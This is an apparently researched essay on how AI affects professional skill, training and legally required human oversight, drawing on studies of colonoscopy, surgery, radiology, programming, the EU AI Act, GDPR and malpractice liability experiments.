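*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, found no lasting decline. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the six experienced endoscopists, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse.

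This is reassuring, but the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps, so it could miss a decline limited to those. The AI had not helped these experienced doctors find more polyps, which may mean they never relied on it much.

Another difference is that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear after the AI is removed. That would fit a lapse of attention. Yuichi Mori, a senior researcher on the Polish study, also co-wrote the Norwegian paper.

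A longer study from Japan also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one hospital in Yokohama from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the examination rooms. In the rooms without it, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and those who started with low rates stayed about the same. But the experience doctors gained over those three years could have made up for any harm from the AI.

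*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points to a more worrying result. Doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. However, an invasive cancer is usually easier to see than a small adenoma, and the hospital did not assign patients at random. The same result could occur if patients with more worrying symptoms tended to go to the rooms without AI.

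Some doctors accept that the Polish endoscopists changed but dispute that this is necessarily bad. In a reply with the same title as the Polish paper, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". Once a tool reliably handles part of a task, people practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest of the task. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for growths might take more care to expose the whole lining of the bowel, including its blind spots.

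That is possible, but the Polish study contains no sign of it. Exposing more of the lining should have led to more findings, at least with the AI on. In their response, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field now needs good clinical studies to test whether the effect is real. Sánchez also calls the finding a signal, meaning that it comes from a single study or from a design that leaves room for other explanations.

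### What doctors and nurses fear

Health workers are much more worried than this evidence alone would justify. Wolters Kluwer's 2026 survey of Americans, *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, found that 77% of doctors, 70% of nurses and 68% of patients were concerned about skill loss from over-reliance on AI. Wolters Kluwer sells software to hospitals. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* found that 88% of doctors were concerned, including those who were only "mildly" so. Doctors with less than ten years in practice were the most worried.

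Both surveys measured opinions about a risk rather than anyone's skills. People may also be poor judges of their own decline, as the accountants' case suggests, so low concern would not have been reassuring either. Experience with a particular tool may reduce worry. Among 124 endoscopists who had used AI in American veterans' hospitals, only a quarter worried about relying on it too much.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

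The strongest reply to all this is that some skills are not worth keeping. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports an example from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System. When keyhole and robotic surgery were spreading, Chehade worried that younger surgeons would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, better technology lets surgeons deal with many of those complications without opening it, so the backup skill is less necessary. Likewise, warehouse pickers who no longer know where everything is have lost nothing they need for the job.

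Colonoscopy shows how AI can improve results even if doctors do get worse without it. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes a study of more than 334,000 examinations at veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. Because the comparison hospitals had not received the devices, the gain is unlikely to come from comparing AI users with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened.

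Suppose AI adds 4.2 points to the detection rate when it is on, and reliance on it caused the entire Polish fall, so that doctors lose 6 points when it is off. Patients would still benefit overall unless the AI was off for more than about 41% of examinations. If it was off for 1%, or three to four days a year, the average gain would be about 4.1 points, and a hospital would be foolish to give that up to protect its doctors' skill at working without AI.

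This reasoning fails if people need the skill to judge the machine. Open surgery was a backup for keyhole surgery, but a keyhole surgeon doesn't need to open the abdomen to see whether a keyhole operation is going well. A radiologist checking an AI's report has to read the scan, which is the skill the AI has taken over. In the earlier example, a checker who caught 40% of the AI's errors lowered the error rate from 10% to 7.8%. If that checker comes to catch only 20%, the error rate is 9.8%, and the employer is paying for a check that barely lowers it.

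Endoscopists also have to find lesions that the AI misses. Sessile serrated lesions are flat growths that can also lead to cancer but look quite different from ordinary adenomas. At the veterans' hospitals, AI did not improve their detection, so finding them still depends mainly on the doctor. The Polish study did not count them in its detection rate. Budzyń and his co-authors agree with their critics that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort.

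The argument also fails if someone has to take over and the work can't wait. A clinic whose AI breaks down can postpone a routine colonoscopy until the next day with little harm, though the patient has to repeat the bowel preparation. An aircraft crew whose navigation display fails must immediately work out where the plane is, using the skills that Casner's pilots had kept least well. Chehade's example has the same limit, since he says surgeons can now handle *many* complications without opening the abdomen. For the rest, a hospital still needs someone who can do open surgery, and as such cases become rarer, each surgeon has fewer chances to stay good at it.

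## How do beginners learn when the AI does the practice work?

Surgeons who rarely open an abdomen have at least learned how, but the people who train after them may never get the chance. Similarly, experts who start checking an AI's work may lose skill they built over years of doing the job, but beginners who start out as checkers have no such skill to draw on. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, explains that experienced radiologists can tell when a scan looks wrong because they have seen thousands of normal and abnormal ones. Trainees develop that sense by struggling with difficult cases and learning why they were mistaken, which they may rarely do if the AI handles the hard part from the beginning.

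Failure to learn a skill is harder to measure than deskilling. A clinic can compare an endoscopist's results before and after it starts using AI, but a beginner has no earlier results. Researchers have to compare beginners who trained with the AI to similar beginners who trained without it, and once every trainee uses it, there is no comparison group left.

### How a robot took away surgeons' practice

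Robotic surgery is a well-documented case of technology, though not AI, taking practice away from trainees. For *Shadow Learning* (2018), the management researcher Matt Beane spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five sites, and interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the senior surgeon needs the trainee (called a resident in America), but a surgeon at a robot's console can operate alone.

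Beane's *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (2020) describes a resident who leads part of an open prostate operation. Six months later, in a four-hour robotic operation, she is unlikely to operate for more than 15 minutes. The senior surgeon knows she needs practice, but also that she would be slower and make more mistakes. In UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), Beane says that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice" with the robot. Many qualified with a licence to use it but lacked crucial skills.

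A minority did become competent, using methods that Beane calls shadow learning because they bent the rules out of sight. They specialised in robotics early, to the detriment of their general training, and rehearsed with simulators and videos. They also looked for chances to operate with little supervision. Some moved temporarily to departments where senior surgeons knew less about the robot, and so were more willing to hand over the controls and less able to notice poor work.

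That is a risky way to train on patients. Beane also found that it produced overspecialised surgeons and too few experts to meet demand. The successful residents may have been more talented or determined to begin with, so copying their methods might not work for everyone.

The junior bank analysts who lost contact with senior partners had a similar problem. Beane describes one group that ignored the new division of labour and analysed company valuations together. The work was slower, and the juniors made mistakes that were hard to catch. But they learned the whole process, and the group discovered that different software packages sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars.

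### How much residents operate now

Surgical robots record who is moving the instruments, which makes lost practice easier to see. *Measurement of trainee autonomy in robotic-assisted lung resections using objective performance indicators* (Guo, Elharake and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 operations from 2022 and 2023. Senior trainees accounted for 23% of the time spent using the instruments and 15% of the distance the instruments moved. Junior trainees accounted for 2% of the time and about none of the distance. Half of the eight senior trainees were not specialising in chest surgery, which may have lowered the senior average.

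*Residents underestimate their robotic performance* (Yoder, Elson and colleagues, 2024) found that residents did far more of the operating. In 66 robotic operations at a community hospital programme in Cincinnati, the typical resident controlled the robot for 51% to 75% of the operation. Many were simpler operations, such as hernia repairs, and senior residents did most of them. Residents also chose which operations to report, so the sample may overstate how much they usually do. Still, the study shows that hospitals can use a robot and let residents operate.

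Residents who are allowed to sit at the surgical robot's console can still get little practice. In *Need for formalized robotic training and curriculum in obstetrics and gynecology residency*, 93% of 75 residents said their programme allowed it, but 60% had never performed half or more of a robotic operation.

Guo and colleagues found no significant link between how much of the operation trainees performed and its length or cost, though blood loss was slightly higher when trainees did more. The sample is too small to rule out that trainees slow the operation. If larger studies produce the same results, senior surgeons will have less reason to keep trainees from the controls.

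### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

The clearest experiment with AI comes from Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a software library none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes and could search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

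The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill a person needs to check AI-written code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to work out what had gone wrong, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

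Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
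| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% average of the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers who would have scored much higher without it, so the assistant may still have lowered their scores. People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so slowing people down is probably not enough to help them learn.

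In its summary of the trial, Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were beginners only at Trio. The trial therefore shows how AI can interfere with learning something new on the job, but not how it affects someone who has never learned to program. It also lasted only about an hour, and the participants had no use for Trio afterwards. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents to impair learning more, because these agents need less human participation.

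### Trainee radiologists and wrong advice

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, studied 20 radiology residents in Turkey. Each resident read descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, along with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk in each. For every case, some residents saw a sound estimate and others saw one that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points. The residents classified the findings and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan.

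Residents in their first three years chose the right plan 77.3% of the time when the AI's estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly 90.7% and 89.3% of the time, respectively. When the AI underestimated the risk of a cancer, the junior residents chose the right plan in only 12 of 25 readings.

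Of the 150 readings in which the AI's estimate was wrong, residents classified the images correctly in 93. In 19.4% of those 93, or about 18, the resident's plan still followed the AI's estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues say these residents altered their plans, but each resident saw each case only once, so nobody knows what they would have planned without the AI. Some may not have known which plan went with which category.

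The senior residents' results are encouraging, although even very experienced radiologists did badly when given wrong suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. It is unclear whether a breast-imaging rotation would give residents the same protection if they spent it checking an AI's readings.

AI can also improve residents' work. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents read 112 mammography examinations alone, then reviewed their answers with AI four weeks later. They changed 9.7% of their classifications, and their detection rate for breasts that experts considered suspicious rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. Some of that gain may have come from having a second look.

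Neither study tested what the residents had learned. When residents in the second study changed their confidence but not their answer, they usually said this was because they trusted the AI, not because they had noticed something new. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that people in experiments repeatedly get better immediate results with AI but show no gain, or even a loss, in what they can do without it. The outcome depends heavily on how people use the AI. Employers have data on far more people, but only on the work those people produce, so nobody knows whether AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

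### How juniors pay for their training

Practice costs money because beginners are slow and need supervision. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano builds on Gary Becker's argument that firms won't pay to teach skills an employee can take to a rival. Employers get around this by giving juniors work that earns the firm money while they learn. For example, a law firm can bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour.

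In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo model what happens when AI takes over beginners' practice work. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains the model's two main assumptions, that a junior can't afford to buy training and can't simply promise to pay for it later. So the junior works for less than the work is worth, and the senior spreads out the teaching to keep that cheap labour for longer.

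AI affects this bargain in two ways. It makes basic work almost worthless, so juniors have less to offer at first. It may also make experts more productive, which raises the value of advanced juniors. Which effect is stronger depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the expertise leverage ratio, a fully trained person's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, training will certainly remain at least as profitable as it was before AI.

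A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose a trained person produces Y a year. A junior works for nothing during training, but can leave at any time and earn whatever they can then produce. Everyone discounts future income at a rate r. To keep the junior from leaving, the firm must always have enough left to teach, so it lets the junior's output grow at the rate r until it reaches Y. If training lasts T years, the junior's work is worth

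T × Y × e^(−rT)

to the firm at the start. This is highest when T is 1 ÷ r, and at that length a trained person produces e times as much as the junior did at the start. With Y at 100 and r at 20%, training lasts five years, and the junior starts at an output of about 37.

If the AI can produce less than 37 by itself, nothing changes. If it can produce more, the firm must immediately teach the junior enough to outperform the AI, which leaves the firm with less knowledge to exchange for the junior's work.

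| AI's output alone | Trained person's output | Ratio | Length of training | Value of the junior's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 5 years | 184 |
| 60 | 100 | 1.67 | 2.6 years | 153 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 1.1 years | 89 |
| 80 | 250 | 3.1 | 5 years | 460 |

If supervising a junior and correcting their mistakes costs the firm 100, the firm will stop hiring juniors in the third case. In the fourth case, training is worth more than before because AI has made experts so much more productive.

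The simplified version also makes short training look better than it is, because it lets the firm pass on knowledge as fast as it likes. In the third case, a junior who found a job would become an expert in just over a year. That might be possible if skill consisted only of facts and instructions, but surgeons and programmers also need practice, which no firm can give them in a week.

### When one firm's saving becomes everyone's shortage

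A firm that stops training juniors avoids the cost and can still hire experts that other firms have trained. If every firm does the same, there will eventually be no new experts to hire. No single firm can prevent this by training more people, because its rivals may hire them away.

The shortage would also take years to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts with 30-year careers, so about 33 retire each year and 33 newly trained people replace them. If firms halve their intake of juniors and training takes five years, the number of experts will stay the same for five years, then fall by about 17 a year, to roughly 830 15 years after the cut. A firm that noticed the problem only when experts became hard to find would have to wait another five years for new juniors to finish training.

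This matters less if AI replaces some of the experts' work too. But if those experts are the ones who check the AI, the profession will lose checkers just as it relies on the AI for more of its work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) extends the analysis from a single expert and novice to a whole economy. There, technology also changes which experts novices learn from, and this affects long-run growth.

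Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could accept lower pay after they qualify, or that governments could subsidise apprenticeships. Rayo prefers to improve education so that graduates start more useful than the AI alone. That would move some of the cost of early training from firms to universities and students, and would work best for skills people can learn without real clients or patients.

### AI that makes the learner do the work

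AI can teach well if it leaves the reasoning to the learner. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more in less time than students in an active-learning class. The tutor had its students complete the steps themselves instead of giving them the answer. The test came immediately after the lessons, so it is unclear how much they would have remembered later.

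Some evidence also comes from people who chose how to practise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice fitted a pattern associated with AI improved more slowly, but users linked to the teams for two elite contests did not. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, those who shifted further towards that pattern did better when AI was not allowed. The contests may select people who use AI to practise more effectively rather than to avoid practising, so ordinary users can't expect the same benefit just by copying them.

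AI could provide practice that the job no longer offers. Wu suggests that it could analyse thousands of a trainee's readings and find patterns in their mistakes that no human teacher would have time to spot. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* notes that earlier randomised trials, which did not use modern AI, showed that practice in virtual reality could improve performance in real operations. Simulators can also present rare emergencies that a surgeon might never encounter during training. The review proposes judging such tools by whether trainees still perform well without the guidance.

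Wu also recommends having trainees interpret a scan before they see the AI's answer. Software could enforce this by hiding the answer until they record their own, which may be more reliable than self-control. In two pilot studies for the Anthropic trial, 25% to 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway.

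## Does legally required human oversight work, and who answers for a missed error?

Lawmakers can require a person to oversee an AI system, but they can't easily make that person reach an independent judgement. The requirement also means that person can be blamed when an error gets through.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The best-known requirement is in the EU's AI Act and covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

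These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for complying were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, the only evidence on whether Article 14 will work comes from experiments and older rules.

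Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias is enough. Workload and fatigue contribute to it, and the employer controls those, but the Act makes the supplier responsible for raising awareness. A supplier could try to comply by adding a warning to the manual. A separate article requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. They argue that courts should read the two articles together and require measures that actually reduce the bias.

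Proving a breach would be hard, because one wrong approval doesn't show that the person deferred to the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for suspicious patterns in the timing of approvals. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer to compare them with. Suppose a supplier treats a hiring system as unfair if women's selection rate is less than 80% of men's. An employer has ten applicants of each sex and invites three women and four men. Women's rate is then 75% of men's, which fails the test, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer could reasonably decide either way.

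Suppliers might also protect themselves by encouraging overseers to distrust the system. That would reduce automation bias, but overseers would wrongly override more correct outputs. If the system is accurate enough, those added overrides would do more harm than the reduction in bias would prevent.

### When following a score counts as an automated decision

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are when a contract requires such a decision, when the person consents to it, and when EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result.

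An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but would not disclose how it had weighed the facts about her, saying its method was a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

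The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Without this ruling, neither SCHUFA nor the bank would have had to explain the result. SCHUFA could have said that it had not made the decision, and the bank could have said that it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

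The ruling makes it harder to disguise an automated decision with a signature, because what matters is how people respond to the score. But a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence, as it was for Northwell's radiologists, who nearly always agreed with their AI. Someone who carefully checks a very accurate system should seldom object, so the more accurate the system is, the harder it is to tell from the agreement rate whether anyone is really checking.

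Article 22 may also protect people less than it seems to, because the remedy is another human review. When Nick van Terheyden appealed Cigna's refusal to pay for his blood test, a second company doctor upheld the refusal.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned decisions made by software alone, some required that officials be free to override it, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice and reject good advice, and neither training nor explanations from the software reliably fix this.

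Green's second criticism is that such policies can make a flawed system acceptable. An agency might hesitate to let an inaccurate algorithm decide who stays in jail before trial. If a judge has the final say, the agency can adopt the same algorithm and argue that the judge will catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the supplier can blame the judge.

Some radiology evidence is more favorable to human checkers. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second readers lowered the share of wrong readings from 25% to 17%. At Northwell, radiologists who overruled the AI about blood clots prevented roughly three errors for each one they introduced.

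The radiologists in both cases had the scan in front of them and years of practice in reading it. Many of the policies Green discusses concern predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't tell from the defendant's file whether such a prediction is right, and may never find out. Green's first claim therefore seems too broad for radiology but plausible for risk scores. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were closer to the judge's position. When they used the better AI, they introduced about two errors for every one they corrected.

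The second claim holds even if some checks work, because most oversight rules ask whether a person is present and has authority, not how many errors that person catches. California's rule that a qualified professional must decide to deny care as medically unnecessary did not stop Cigna from having doctors sign denials in batches. (The warehouse quota laws at least deal with pace, though they set no maximum.)

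Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case. Northwell could probably pass this test for its blood-clot software, but an agency with only a job description for the overseer could not. The obvious drawback is delay, which matters if the algorithm would have replaced something worse.

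### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over what went wrong. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

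One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Public accounts still put much of the blame on the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments. They made serious mistakes, but the aircraft's designers and the pilots' training had helped create the situation.

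Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the means to do it. Whether someone has those means is a useful test of whether they are in a moral crumple zone. A radiologist who must approve 60 reports an hour may have no realistic way to catch a subtle error. A colleague who has ample time but signs without opening the scan can't blame the system in the same way.

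Doctors disagree about who should be legally responsible for harm involving AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be responsible, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. In the United States, patients have sued the supplier of TruDi, a device that tracks surgeons' instruments.

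### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how potential jurors might decide one. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which used two hypothetical cases and had more than 1,300 participants. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the patient sued. The researchers varied what participants heard about the AI.

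| What jurors heard | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. People were much more likely to blame the radiologist for missing a bleed if the AI had found it. It made little difference if the AI had missed it too, and the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. People became more forgiving when they learned that the AI was fallible.

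A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, looked at the order of reading. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the warning. In the other, the radiologist first read it without AI, found no bleed, and then looked again after the warning. With a single reading, 106 of 142 people (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) with two readings. The lower figure is close to the one for radiologists who had no AI, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out.

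AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That can't fully explain the result, because this radiologist overruled the AI. People may have thought it was careless to look only once after a warning. The versions differed in both the number of readings and their order, so we can't tell from the experiment whether looking twice after the warning would have protected the radiologist just as well.

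The participants answered an online questionnaire individually. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and many cases settle before they reach a jury. The experiment also did not test whether a second reading helps when the AI misses the bleed.

German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested doctors as well as laypeople. In the study's hypothetical case, chemotherapy harmed a cancer patient. The doctor had given either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and had either followed or rejected an AI's advice. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7.

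| Dose the doctor gave | Dose the AI advised | American adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In the last two rows, the doctor gave the patient the same unusual treatment. Americans and German doctors rated it clearly more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. Among German laypeople, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. The 248 German doctors came from four academic hospitals. All the answers date from 2023 and 2024, so opinions may have changed since.

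### When it pays to override

These results give doctors a reason to agree with the AI whether or not it is right. Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans, and the radiologist is 99% sure that each flag is false. Overriding all of them would spare 990 patients an unnecessary follow-up but miss about ten real problems. That is better for patients only if a missed problem does less than 99 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up. Missing a brain bleed may well do more harm than that, in which case the radiologist should follow the AI, but missing a harmless cyst does not.

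A radiologist who thinks only about lawsuits will follow the AI in both cases. Patients and insurers pay for the 990 follow-ups, while the radiologist may have to answer for the ten misses. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* and adds that the extra tests also cause patients anxiety and discomfort.

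Overriding an AI also takes more work than agreeing with it. In an example from Toro-Tobon's *Clinician in the loop* (2026), a specialist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it to be a benign cyst, but an AI marks it as highly suspicious. To overrule the AI, the specialist has to document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. Toro-Tobon argues that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from its developers to doctors.

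Doctors have less reason to challenge an AI's all-clear. If both miss a problem, the AI's mistake may make the doctor's mistake look more understandable, especially once a jury learns how often such mistakes happen. The patient then has a weaker case against the doctor and might have to sue the manufacturer or the hospital instead.

Reading the scan first seems to reduce the legal risk of disagreeing with the AI, but it takes time. If the AI drafts the report instead, the radiologist has no earlier reading to show a court. The employer saves time, while the radiologist may bear the added legal risk. Reading first also doesn't guarantee better decisions, since it did little to protect the radiologists in Milan from the AI's mistakes.

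### Utah's acne prescriptions

Some regulators are trying to relax human oversight step by step. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the rules in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample.

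How much the early stages can reveal depends on how common the errors are. If the AI makes a mistake in a share p of cases, the chance of at least one mistake among n patients is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| AI's true error rate | Chance of at least one error in the first 100 patients | Chance of at least one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

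If the doctors find no errors in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be about 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it is probably below 0.6%, which may be low enough for a mild acne cream.

These figures assume the doctors notice every error. If Utah's reviewers missed two-thirds of them, as the primary-care doctors did with AI-drafted messages, a clean record over 500 patients would be compatible with an error rate of about 1.8%. The reviewers can also catch only errors that show up in the information they have. If a patient didn't mention a pregnancy and the AI failed to ask, the file might look fine.

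A low overall error rate can also hide a problem in a small group. Suppose 25 of the first 500 patients have a condition that rules out the usual treatment. Even if the AI handles all 25 correctly, its true error rate for such patients could be as high as 11%.

The weekly samples are better at detecting a large change than a rare mistake. Suppose a doctor checks 20 prescriptions a week. If an update pushes the error rate to 2%, the first week's sample has a 33% chance of containing an error, and the first four weeks' samples together have an 80% chance. At an error rate of 0.1%, the doctor would come across an error about once a year. Because the doctor reviews decisions the AI has already made, the patient may have been using the wrong cream for days.

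Even so, the scheme has an advantage over always requiring a doctor's approval. Like the certification of Vara's mammogram software, it allows some cases to go without a doctor's review, and it makes the reduction in checking explicit. A doctor approving a ten-thousandth acne prescription would probably pay little attention to it. The same stages would be much harder to defend for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000, because more likely than not, none of the first 500 patients would die.

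### Should doctors keep responsibility for treatment?

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) summarises their case for still keeping doctors responsible for treatment. A diagnosis can be right or wrong, but choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Clinical trials often leave out people with several illnesses, and a patient's goals may differ from what the trial measured. A doctor may therefore have good reason to depart from the technically correct answer, and Parsons and Rodman want someone to be accountable for that choice.

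They define the doctor's lasting role as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty". They argue that a doctor who will have to face the patient again weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose.

Others think that doctors will increasingly get in the way. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports the argument that AI now outperforms doctors at gathering information, choosing tests, diagnosing and recommending treatment. Its proponents, whom Advisory Board (2026) also covers, oppose having doctors work alongside AI. One study they cite found that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in about 16% of 302. The two sets of cases differed in size, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. However, the study concerns diagnosis, which Parsons and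 Rodman are willing to concede. The claims about treatment are a more direct challenge to their position, at least where guidelines cover the case and most patients would want the same thing.

Having something to lose can also distort a doctor's judgement. The mock-jury results suggest that when an AI flags something, a doctor who fears a lawsuit may order a scan the patient doesn't need. A company can also answer for a decision, since a court can make it pay for the harm its system causes.

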